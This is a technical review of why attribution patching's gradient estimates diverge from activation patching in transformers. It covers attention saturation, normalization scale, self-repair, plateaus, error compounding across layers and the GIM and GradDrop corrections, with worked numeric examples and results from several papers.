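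Raising the temperature also increases the gradient of a saturated weight. In the running example, a temperature of 2 raises p(1 − p) from 0.0003 to 0.018. The estimated change for a fall of 10 is still at most 0.18 in size, while the true change is 0.880. The increase is just as large for a position with a weight of 0.0003 as for one with a weight of 0.9997, so GIM can also raise the score of a position that had almost no weight. Edin and colleagues developed the temperature adjustment empirically, choosing what best approximated removing several scores at once while still giving faithful explanations.

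GIM's second change treats the normalization scale as a constant, as Nanda suggested for attribution patching. The third change halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input, such as queries and keys, attention weights and values, or the two branches of a gated MLP. Edin and colleagues illustrate it with a query of 4x and a key of 5x, whose product is 180 at x = 3. Setting x to 0 changes the product by −180, but multiplying the gradient at x = 3 by the change in x gives −360. This estimate counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key, so halving the gradient gives the correct value.

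Halving the gradient gives the right answer because x falls to zero. If x falls only from 3 to 2, the product changes by −100. The ordinary gradient gives −120 and the halved gradient gives −60, so halving doubles the error. If only the key changes, the ordinary gradient is exact and halving it gives half the true change. Since patching usually compares similar prompts, many patches may be closer to these cases than to the case where x falls to zero.

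### Circuit scores and component scores

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. They used GIM's gradients to score edges in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They report that GIM achieved the best results on the benchmark's circuit localization track.

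They also used GIM to score input tokens, and in that setting examined what each change contributed. Halving the gradients and fixing the normalization scale helped much more together than separately. The temperature adjustment improved the scores further in most models but sometimes made them worse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they could not establish why. They caution that the temperature affects the gradient in several ways, so they cannot say whether the improvement comes from correcting self-repair.

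Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with activation patching of individual components and found that GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on IOI, the top-5 relative error rose from 18% with attribution patching to 55% with GIM, and for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion it rose from 52% to 78%. Other differences were small. For Llama-3.1-8B on Greater-Than, for example, the error rose from 19.5% to 21.2%. The exception was GPT-2 on Greater-Than, where the error fell from 44% to 41%, although GIM still identified fewer of the most important heads.

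Zhang and Wang do not take this as a refutation of GIM, because GIM is meant to find faithful circuits made of edges, while they measured the accuracy of scores for single components. These aims conflict when two positions are redundant. Activation patching then gives each a score near zero, while GIM is designed to give them higher scores. The higher scores count as error in this comparison, but they could be useful in a circuit test, which patches many components together. The top-5 error also penalizes scores that are all too small by the same factor, as halving gradients might make them, even if the ranking is right. This scaling can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking got worse for GPT-2 on Greater-Than even as the error fell.

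GIM is therefore a poor choice for approximating activation patching one component at a time, and its benchmark results do not contradict this. The query-key fix is a better justified correction for saturation for that purpose, though neither Zhang and Wang nor Edin and colleagues tested it.

### How much of an effect depends on attention weights

A query or key affects the output only through the attention weights. A patch to the residual stream can also act through the values that heads copy and through the MLPs, so a poor estimate of the softmax may matter less. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of the effect of such a patch depends on changes in attention.

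They used six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters and 78 tasks, mostly about grammar, factual knowledge and sentiment. In each run they replaced the whole residual stream at one position and layer with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers. They patched the last token of each region of the sentence, such as the subject, at every second layer, as well as the final state from which the model computes its answer. They then repeated each patch with the attention weights of all later heads frozen at their values from the base prompt. Over 18,221 combinations of model, task, region and layer, the patches kept 90% of their summed effect when attention was frozen.

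An estimate that missed every change in attention but was otherwise exact would therefore lose about a tenth of the summed effect. Overestimating those changes could produce a larger error. The total also hides differences between patches, because large effects dominate it and positive and negative contributions can cancel. It includes even patches close to the output, which have little or no attention after them. The result does not apply to queries and keys, because freezing the attention weights would remove the entire effect of patching either one.

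Attention mattered much more when Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only a learned direction in the residual stream. They found these directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the contrasting answer. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect of these patches. In one movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the learned direction at the verb in layer 10 had more than eight times the effect of patching the whole residual stream there, and freezing attention removed 89% of it. A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state because it doesn't have to match the change that the prompts produce. Training can align it with whatever raises a head's attention score, so that the patch passes the log(1/α) threshold even where replacing the whole state would leave attention almost unchanged.

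## Normalization scale and large interventions

Even a patch that leaves every attention weight unchanged usually changes the length of the residual stream, and therefore the normalization scale before each later block. Normalization divides the whole stream by this scale, so a patch that carries information about one name also rescales everything else at that position. The resulting linearization error depends on the patch's direction and on its length relative to the stream's.

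### The derivative of normalization

RMSNorm turns a stream vector x into x/s, where the scale s is proportional to the length of x. Adding a small patch δ adds δ/s to the output, but it also changes s, which rescales the rest of the output. To find the change in s, we can split the patch into a part parallel to x and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part lengthens or shortens x directly. The perpendicular part hardly changes the length at first, just as the hypotenuse of a long, thin right triangle is barely longer than its long side. If x̂ is x divided by its length, the parallel part is (x̂ · δ)x̂, and the first-order change in the output is

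(1/s) [δ − (x̂ · δ)x̂]

The derivative divides the patch δ by the scale s and removes the part of δ parallel to the vector x. That part drops out because it changes x and s by the same percentage. Freezing the scale gives δ/s, which keeps the parallel part. LayerNorm behaves the same way after it subtracts the vector's mean, and its other steps are linear.

For example, a normalization that divides a vector by its length maps (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8).

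| Patch added to (3, 4) | True change in output | Derivative | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−8, 6) | (−1.05, 0.09) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| (2, −4) | (0.4, −0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.4, −0.8) |

The first patch is parallel to the vector and doubles it, so the output doesn't change, but freezing the scale gives a predicted change of (0.6, 0.8). The second patch is perpendicular to the vector, so both estimates give the same change, of length 2, while the true change has length 1.05. A perpendicular patch always turns the vector by less than 90 degrees, so the length of the true change stays below 1.41 however long the patch is.

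The third patch replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0), which has the same length. The scale stays at 5, so freezing it gives the exact output, while the derivative wrongly removes the part of the patch parallel to (3, 4). A frozen scale always gives an output that points in the right direction but may have the wrong length.

The third case helps explain why attribution patching worked badly for residual streams near the final layer. Nanda had expected it to work almost perfectly there, because little remains except one normalization and the linear unembedding, and he blamed LayerNorm for the poor result. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the base prompt and 3 on the contrasting prompt, and the two final streams have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Swapping the streams changes the logit difference by 6. Freezing the normalization scale also gives an estimate of 6, but the full derivative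 gives 4.8 because it removes the part of the patch that points opposite to the old stream.

For most patches to single components, the two estimates should differ less. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04. Nanda therefore guesses that normalization doesn't matter much for small patches. He considers freezing the scale principled if the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does.

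### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Nanda calls LayerNorm "a particularly thorny non-linearity". To test how much of the error it causes, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from four GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with its average over many tokens, a fixed number, which leaves only linear operations. Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the models, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as the originals. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies with LayerNorm in place for the same number of training steps.

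They first looked at direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component adds to the logits directly, excluding its effects through later components. It divides the component's output by the final normalization scale from the unmodified run, then multiplies by the unembedding. The exact contribution is the difference in logits after subtracting the component's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. The average error for attention heads was 49% of the average size of the exact contribution in the original GPT-2 Small, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

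The zero follows from algebra, since the final normalization is the only nonlinear step between the final stream and the logits. The 49% is more informative because it came entirely from freezing a single scale.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small on 480 IOI prompts. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation about three times as large (0.082). Baroni and colleagues suggest that the errors come mainly from other nonlinearities.

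This counts against Nanda's view, especially because he expected LayerNorm to cause the most error in whole-stream patches. But the test covers one small model and one task, and it leaves out head outputs and neurons. It also compares two sets of fine-tuned weights. The model without LayerNorm was trained with an extra loss that encouraged streams at different positions to have similar standard deviations, and the control was not. Removing LayerNorm also changed attention. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%.

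Removing LayerNorm may also have increased the linearization error in other nonlinear steps. With LayerNorm, doubling a residual stream leaves the attention scores unchanged. Without it, doubling the streams behind both a query and a key roughly quadruples their score, which can push the softmax into saturation. The added error in attention could then offset the error removed with LayerNorm, leaving the total about the same. A more direct test would keep the original weights and run activation patching twice, once with the normalization scales recomputed and once with them frozen. The difference between the two results would measure how much of the effect depends on the scale.

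Baroni and colleagues also found that GPT-2 uses the normalization scale to adjust its confidence. The last MLP layer contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. They hardly change which token is most likely, but they change the length of the residual stream vector, so the final normalization makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter. Replacing any of the top three confidence neurons with its average value increased the prediction loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Attribution patching with the scales frozen in the backward pass will miss what these neurons do through the scale.

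### Scale changes after ablation

Researchers often ablate a component by replacing its output with zero, with its average, or with its output on unrelated text (a resample ablation). The model's performance often falls by less than the component's direct contribution would suggest, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies this effect in attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which is the head's contribution to that logit at the original normalization scale. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, self-repair is about 0.3.

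They expected later attention heads and MLPs to cause nearly all of it. But when they ablated a head and froze everything after it except the normalization scale, part of the lost logit still came back. If S is the scale before the ablation, S′ is the scale after it, and the ablation affects nothing else, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term comes from rescaling the existing logit. If the stream's norm shrinks, S′ is smaller than S and this term increases a positive logit.

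Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation reduces that contribution to zero and raises S/S′ to 1.02. The first term is 0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss because it multiplies the whole logit. If S/S′ were above about 1.053, removing the helpful head would increase the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they set the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero. In that model, the last layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization could have changed in response.

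The stream tends to get shorter because components often write in similar directions. A head that strongly boosts the correct token probably writes in a similar direction to other components that boost it, so removing its output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the lost length. For one Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of them with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

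The scale's overall contribution to self-repair is harder to determine. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but elsewhere they describe the figure as up to around 30% of self-repair. In the example above, where the direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair is 0.3, the scale would account for 0.15 under the first description and at most 0.09 under the second. They also capped each token's share between 0 and 100% before averaging, to exclude extreme values. This can inflate the average, since shares of −50% and 50% average to zero but give 25% after capping. They call the measure directional rather than precise, though it establishes that the effect is common. Their models were small and date from before 2024, but the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues later measured in GPT-2 Small is consistent with the same mechanism.

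The derivative of normalization captures most of this kind of self-repair. In the example with a logit of 10, if the parallel part of the patch causes the change in length, the derivative predicts a fall of about 0.30, close to the true 0.31, while a frozen scale predicts 0.50. The full derivative is therefore better for a head ablation that slightly shortens the stream. A frozen scale is better at the final normalization when a patch replaces the whole stream with another of similar length.

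The metric also affects how much the scale matters. On IOI, the logit difference in GPT-2 Small is around 3, so the same 2% change in scale adds only 0.06 to it. This may partly explain why Baroni and colleagues found a large scale error for single logits but no improvement in attribution patching on IOI, where they used logit differences.

To limit scale-driven self-repair, Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length the most. Freezing LayerNorm changes the intervention, so the result no longer matches what ordinary activation patching measures. A researcher who freezes the scales in the estimate but not in the reference run would count scale-driven self-repair as linearization error.

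### Patch size relative to the stream

Normalization also means that a patch is small or large only relative to the stream. If both become ten times longer, the normalized output changes by the same amount as before. The following table gives the error from a single normalization when the patch is perpendicular to the stream. The output has length 1, as in the earlier example.

| Patch length ÷ stream length | Length of true change | Length of linear estimate | Length of error | Error relative to true change |
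|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.5 | 0.118 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.765 | 1 | 0.414 | 54% |
| 2 | 1.051 | 2 | 1.236 | 118% |
| 10 | 1.342 | 10 | 9.050 | 674% |

For short patches, doubling the length roughly quadruples the error. For long ones, the true change levels off while the linear estimate keeps growing. A quadratic term improves the estimate for short patches but can make it overshoot badly for long ones.

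This is why attribution patching is more accurate for patches to head outputs than for patches to whole residual streams. A head's output is only one of many vectors that add up to the stream. By the end of GPT-2 Small, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and a whole-stream patch can change all of them at once. If the streams on the two prompts have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the change has the same norm as the stream.

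The same reasoning applies to the first MLP layer, where the estimates were also poor. Few components have added to the stream at that point, so a patch of a given length is larger relative to the stream. Another explanation, from Nanda, is that this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding in GPT-2 Small, so patching it has the same problem as interpolating between two embeddings.

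Length is only a rough guide, since a short patch in a sensitive direction can have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz's patches along learned directions are an example, because a patch along one direction cannot be longer than the full difference between the streams.

At the other extreme, researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a large vector to the stream. If we add (−800, 600) to (3, 4), the normalized result is (−0.797, 0.604). The added vector alone would give (−0.8, 0.6), so the original stream has almost no effect on the input to the next block. Doubling the added vector barely changes the result, but a linear estimate of the change would double, so the estimate fails at this scale.

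After a very large vector is added to the residual stream, later blocks can't easily restore the original information. Each block takes a normalized input, so its output stays roughly its usual size whatever the stream's norm, and adding that output barely changes the stream's direction. The added vector then largely determines the prediction at that position. Other positions are less affected because attention copies from the normalized stream and doesn't pass on the vector's full norm, so the text that follows can remain coherent.

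A long stream also makes the gradient smaller, because the derivative of normalization divides by the scale. Some streams are long even without steering. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 3 increased the length of the first token's stream from about 500 to 3,600. This reduces the first-order effect of a perpendicular patch of fixed length on the normalized vector to about a seventh of what it was. The smaller slope can still be accurate, since the patch is now a much smaller part of the stream. It becomes an error when the patch is large enough to remove most of the stream's length.

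### The error of one layer's Jacobian

Normalization is only the first step in each block, so a layer's total error also includes error from its attention and MLP. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured this error in Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied the vector that one layer adds to the stream by a number α and added the result to the next layer's input. They compared the actual change in the next layer's output with the change predicted by its Jacobian, for 46 randomly chosen cases and values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. When |α| was below 0.1, the error was consistently around 5% of the actual change.

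The tested vector is the previous layer's contribution, which is normally only part of the stream. If it were a fifth as long as the stream, setting α to 0.1 would add a vector 2% as long as the stream. For a perpendicular patch, a single normalization would then cause an error of about 1%, well below the layer's 5% error. Under that assumption, attention and the MLP would account for most of the error, which is consistent with Baroni and colleagues' conclusion about attribution patching.

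The 5% figure does not apply to ordinary patches. Replacing a layer's contribution with zero corresponds to an α of −1, ten times larger than the perturbations that figure describes. If the quadratic term caused all of the error, the relative error would grow in proportion to the size of α and reach roughly 50% at α = −1, but higher-order terms could make it larger or smaller. Patrawala and colleagues also chose cases in which the next layer partly cancelled the previous layer's contribution, so other pairs of layers may behave differently. They measured the output of only one layer, while attribution patching differentiates through every layer up to the metric.

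In their experiments, the next layer's cancelling response grew roughly linearly with α between −1 and 1, but began to weaken in most sampled cases once α exceeded about 2. This suggests that extrapolating from small perturbations would overestimate how strongly the next layer counteracts a very large one.

### Plateaus

When researchers move the residual stream gradually from one activation to another, the output sometimes stays almost constant for much of the path, called a plateau, and then changes abruptly. Plateaus are a form of saturation, but the nonlinear steps that cause them can be anywhere between the patched activation and the output.

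Attention and normalization can each produce one. In the attention example, a query moves in a straight line while two keys stay fixed, and the gap between the keys' scores falls from 8 to −8. In the normalization example, the residual stream moves from (5, 1) to (−5, 1). Here t is the fraction of the path covered.

| t | Attention weight on the first key | First coordinate after normalization |
|---|---|---|
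| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.018 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | −0.98 |

In both columns, about 95% of the change happens in the middle half of the path. For normalization, the slope at the start predicts a total change of −0.075, while the true change is −1.96. A frozen scale gives the correct total change because both vectors have the same length, but it predicts a steady change along the path, so it misses the plateau.

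This normalization example requires two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. The residual streams from two prompts that differ by one name probably point in much more similar directions, so normalization alone is unlikely to cause plateaus between them. Attention can produce plateaus if the gap between two scores changes by a large amount. MLP neurons can also contribute, because GELU's output stays near zero until its input is high enough.

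Real paths can also bend in ways the attention example leaves out. When a patch changes the stream at one position, the scores between that position's query and the keys at earlier positions change linearly with t before normalization. The position's score with itself changes quadratically, because the patch alters both its query and its key.

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of a patch that starts on a plateau and crosses its edge, but overestimates the effect of one that starts near the middle of the transition. If the base point in the normalization example were at t = 0.5, the slope would predict a change of −5 over the rest of the path, about five times the true change of −0.98.

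## How error builds up or cancels across layers

The 5% error that Patrawala and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B came from a single layer. In attribution patching, an error in one layer passes through all the later ones, which can enlarge it, shrink it, or offset it with errors of the opposite sign.

### The error recursion

Suppose a patch has changed the residual stream entering a layer from x to x + d. For now, we can treat the streams at all token positions as one long vector. The stream leaving the layer then changes by

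d_next = J·d + r(d)

J is the layer's Jacobian at x. It includes the skip connection, which carries the old stream past the layer unchanged. The remainder r(d) is whatever the Jacobian misses, and for small d it is roughly proportional to the square of d. Attribution patching drops the remainder at every layer, so its estimate of the deviation, d̂, simply becomes J·d̂. Subtracting the estimate from the true deviation gives a recursion for the error e = d − d̂:

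e_next = J·e + r(d)

The first term is the old error, carried forward by the Jacobian. The second is new error, and its size depends on the true deviation rather than the estimated one. There is no error at the patch itself, where the deviation d₀ is known exactly. After three layers, the error is

e₃ = J₃J₂r₁(d₀) + J₃r₂(d₁) + r₃(d₂)

Each layer's remainder propagates through the Jacobians of all later layers. This formula is exact because every Jacobian is evaluated on the base run and the remainders contain everything the Jacobians leave out.

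As an example, suppose the stream is a single number x and a layer maps it to x + 0.1x². The slope is 1 + 0.2x, and the remainder for a change d in x is 0.1d². The stream starts at 1, and the patch adds 0.5.

| Layers | True change | Linear estimate | Old error carried forward | New remainder | Total error | Error relative to true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 4.0% |
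| 2 | 0.802 | 0.732 | 0.0305 | 0.0391 | 0.0696 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 1.062 | 0.911 | 0.0865 | 0.0643 | 0.1508 | 14.2% |

The error builds up here because every layer curves upward, so the remainders all have the same sign. A layer that curves downward can reduce the error instead. If the second layer maps x to x − 0.1x², its slope at the base point is 0.78, which reduces the old error from 0.0250 to 0.0195. Its remainder is −0.0391, so the total error is −0.0196, or −4.4% of the true change, and the estimate goes from slightly too low to slightly too high. If the coefficient were 0.056 instead of 0.1, the remainder would cancel what is left of the old error almost exactly.

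A perfectly linear layer adds no error of its own, but it can increase or decrease the relative error it receives. This can't happen when the deviation is a single number, because the layer multiplies the error and the true deviation by the same factor. When the deviation is a vector, the error can point in a different direction from the true deviation, so the layer can scale the two differently. Suppose the true deviation is (1, 0.2) and the estimate is (1, 0), an error of about 20%. A linear layer that sets the second coordinate to zero removes the error completely. One that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 2 gives a true deviation of (0.1, 0.4) and an estimate of (0.1, 0), an error of 97%.

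### Tracing an error to its layers

The recursion also gives a cheap way to find out which layers an error comes from. Let d_ℓ be the true deviation after ℓ layers and g_ℓ the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream at that depth, taken on the base run. The product g_ℓ·d_ℓ is a linear estimate of the patch's effect that uses the real response of the first ℓ layers and linearizes only the rest. At ℓ = 0, it is the ordinary attribution patching estimate. Each step to the next layer replaces one linearized response with the real one, so the change in the product is exactly that layer's contribution to the error:

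g_ℓ₊₁·d_ℓ₊₁ − g_ℓ·d_ℓ = g_ℓ₊₁·r_ℓ₊₁(d_ℓ)

In the three-layer example, with the final number as the metric, the products are 0.9108, 0.9487, 0.9973 and 1.0616. The layers contribute the differences between successive products, which are 0.0379, 0.0486 and 0.0643. If the metric is a nonlinear function of the final stream, one more term accounts for that nonlinearity.

The backward pass of attribution patching already provides the gradients, and the patched run of activation patching provides the deviations. The breakdown therefore needs no further model runs for a component already patched, as long as the streams from both runs were saved. However, attributing a layer's whole share of the error to that layer can be misleading, because each remainder depends on the true deviation entering the layer, which includes the remainders of earlier layers. A small early remainder could push a later head's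 attention score past the edge of a plateau, and most of the error would then be attributed to the layer containing that head.

### The missing theorem for the whole depth

It would be useful to have a limit on the total error that depends only on properties of the individual layers. For a composition of two functions of one variable, the chain rule gives

(g∘f)″ = g″·(f′)² + g′·f″

The later function's second derivative is multiplied by the square of the earlier function's slope, and the earlier function's second derivative is multiplied by the later function's slope. If every layer's slope is at most ρ and its second derivative at most κ, both in absolute value, then the second derivative of L composed layers is at most κρ^(L−1)(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(L−1)) in absolute value. The values below use κ = 0.2, the second derivative in the example above.

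| Largest slope ρ | Bound for 12 layers | Bound for 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 59 | 5,200 |

A small difference in slope determines whether the error bound shrinks, grows steadily or grows exponentially. In a transformer, the skip connection alone contributes a slope of 1, so the slope is usually above 1 in at least some directions.

Zhang and Wang do not state a theorem for the whole depth of the network because, they say, compositional curvature bounds can grow multiplicatively with depth. They cite a 2024 paper by Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab on these bounds, which limit a network's curvature by combining limits on its layers. Zhang and Wang's own guarantees cover one component, one input and one patch at a time.

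A compositional bound would guarantee a limit on the error without probing the Hessian separately for each patch. But it would have to assume the worst case in every layer, with all the curvatures pushing the error in the same direction. The examples with errors of 8.7% and −4.4% would get the same bound, because they differ only in the sign of one layer's curvature. The bound for a deep transformer could therefore be huge even when the error on real patches is small.

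Mixed second derivatives are another obstacle. In the example, the deviation entering the second layer is 0.625, of which 0.5 is the original patch and 0.125 is the first layer's response to it. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, twice the product of the two parts, which makes up about a third of the second layer's remainder and depends on both parts. In a residual network, the deviation entering a late layer is the sum of the patch and the responses of every layer in between, so there are many cross terms. Zhang and Wang mention that if these terms are ignored and the later Hessians are held at their base values, the total error is roughly the sum of one quadratic term per layer. They offer this only as intuition and do not prove it.

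### Errors by depth and by layer

If errors usually compounded, deeper models should have much larger ones. Zhang and Wang report median relative errors for attribution patching in models with 12 to 32 layers:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Residual stream | Neurons before activation function | Neurons after activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 5.1% | 42.1% | 32.8% | – |
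| Pythia-410M | 24 | 4.1% | 45.4% | 35.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 7.4% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 5.4% | – | – | – |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | – | – | 35.4% | 6.2% |

The choice of component affects error far more than the number of layers does. Pythia-410M has twice as many layers as GPT-2 Small, but its error is slightly lower for heads and slightly higher for residual streams. These figures are medians over typical components, so a few important components could still have large errors. The models also differ in width, architecture and training data, any of which could offset an effect of depth.

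Comparing layers within a model avoids some of these problems, because a patch to an early layer passes through more of the network than a patch to a late one. Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the Hessian changes along the patch for every attention head in GPT-2, on 20 prompts. Each estimate covers everything downstream of the head. The median fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, or by a factor of about 1.8 per layer on average. We would expect this if each additional layer made the response less regular, and Zhang and Wang attribute it to the later layers' shorter path to the output.

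Normalization could produce a similar pattern without any accumulation, because a patch of fixed length has less effect on a longer stream. The Hessian's rate of change involves a third derivative, which is inversely proportional to the cube of the stream's length. If the stream grew about nine times longer between the first layer and the last, and the rest of the computation responded in the same way, this alone would explain the 650-fold drop. Measuring each patch as a fraction of the stream's length before estimating the rate would help separate the two explanations.

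In Gemma-2-2B, the same measurement shows no such trend. The medians stay between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout its 26 layers, with occasional spikes for individual heads in layers 3 and 7. Zhang and Wang suggest that Gemma spreads the nonlinearity more evenly because groups of its attention heads share keys and values and its MLPs are gated. They did not test this by changing either feature, and Gemma 2 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, such as normalizing each block's output as well as its input.

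The Hessian's rate of change is also an incomplete measure of error. It bounds only the error that remains after adding the quadratic term, and that bound grows with the cube of the patch's length. The median rate is lower in Gemma-2-2B than in GPT-2 (0.0002 against 0.0014), but the typical patch is more than six times longer, and the median remaining error is about 20 times larger.

In Pythia-410M, first-order estimates are least reliable in the middle layers. Zhang and Wang measured the ratio of the quadratic term's size to the first-order estimate on the IOI task, using only the quarter of heads with the largest true effects. The ratio was highest in layers 11–15 of 24, where they locate the circuit for the task. Heads in these layers have fewer layers after them than heads in layer 2, so path length cannot explain the pattern. Heads in the circuit may depend on a few strongly nonlinear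 steps shortly after them, such as attention moving from one name to another. The ratio can also be high simply because the first-order estimate is small.

### Curvature at the component and downstream

Error can also arise at the component itself, before the patch reaches any later layer. Zhang and Wang conclude that this source is minor because, as mentioned earlier, the network's curvature differs from that of a neuron's own activation function by a factor of 2–66, and the correlation between the two is only 0.04. They reason that most of the path after a neuron is linear or nearly so and would not amplify the neuron's curvature, while interactions across layers add curvature unrelated to the neuron.

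However, their own measurements on neurons suggest that most of the error is local for a typical neuron patched before its activation function. The true effect is the same whether the patch comes before or after the function, so the function itself causes any extra error in patches made before it. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for patches before the function and 6.2% for patches after it, over 27,393 measurements of each kind.

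The chain rule can explain how local curvature could matter this much and still be uncorrelated with the network's curvature. If f is the activation function and N is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the network's curvature is N″·(f′)² + N′·f″. The local curvature f″ is multiplied by the downstream slope N′, which can be positive for one neuron and negative for another. Suppose a GELU neuron has an input of 0, where f′ is 0.5 and f″ is about 0.80, with N′ = 0.01 and N″ = 0.002. The network's curvature is then 0.0085, of which 0.0080 comes from the activation function's curvature. If N′ were −0.01, the network's curvature would be −0.0075, so two neurons with identical local curvature would have nearly opposite effects on the error.

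The local correction that Zhang and Wang tested, as written, is ½f″δ², which omits the downstream slope. In this example it would be 94 times too large. That could explain why it gave errors above 750%, but it is hard to reconcile with their finding that the network's curvature is larger than f″. If f″ were always at most half the network's curvature, the correction would be too small to raise the quadratic error by more than half. The two results may come from different ways of averaging over neurons, or a minority of neurons may dominate one of them.

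For attention heads and residual streams, all of the error arises downstream by definition, because a head's output is added to the stream through a matrix and there is no nonlinearity at the component. Errors are about ten times larger for whole streams than for heads, even though both pass through the same kinds of layers. This fits the earlier explanation that a larger patch causes a larger error.

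### Opposing effects and GradDrop

Errors from different layers can cancel, which improves the estimate, but the estimate can get much worse when the effects themselves cancel. A component affects the output directly, through the skip connections, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too strong, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low. If it is 20% too strong, the estimated total has the wrong sign.

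Kramár and colleagues identified this as the second main reason, after saturated attention, why attribution patching misses important components. They proposed GradDrop, the other half of their AtP\* method, to correct it. For each layer, GradDrop sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding the output at its base value, and recomputes the estimate for every component. It then averages the absolute values of each component's estimates and multiplies by L/(L − 1), where L is the number of layers. This factor corrects for the estimate made when the component's own layer is dropped, which is always zero.

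Suppose a model has 12 layers and a single later layer causes the entire indirect effect in the example above. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11, or 0.10, which is ten times the ordinary estimate. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, since with 24 layers the score would be 0.053. The score has no sign and is useful only for ranking. When effects don't cancel, it stays close to the ordinary estimate. If the indirect effect were 0.50 instead of −0.99, the ordinary estimate would be 1.50 and the GradDrop score 1.45.

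Kramár and colleagues explain the method by splitting the gradient into paths. A path from the component to the output can pass through any subset of the later layers, so 11 later layers give 2,048 paths. The ordinary estimate adds up all the paths, while dropping a layer removes every path that passes through it. If positive and negative paths nearly cancel in the full sum, removing some of them usually makes the rest cancel less completely. This argument is plausible, but the remaining paths could also cancel.

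The AtP* paper checked for cancellation in three Pythia-12B neurons, the most serious misses by attribution patching that GradDrop corrected on the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that have a direct effect. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect must have been at least 11.2 times the total, so a 9% error in it could have reduced the estimate to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its ratio provides no evidence of cancellation, though attribution patching could still have missed it because two indirect paths cancelled.

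In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged. It needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused, and this computation is wasted if there is nothing to correct. Averaging over many prompt pairs already removes much of the problem, so they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting.

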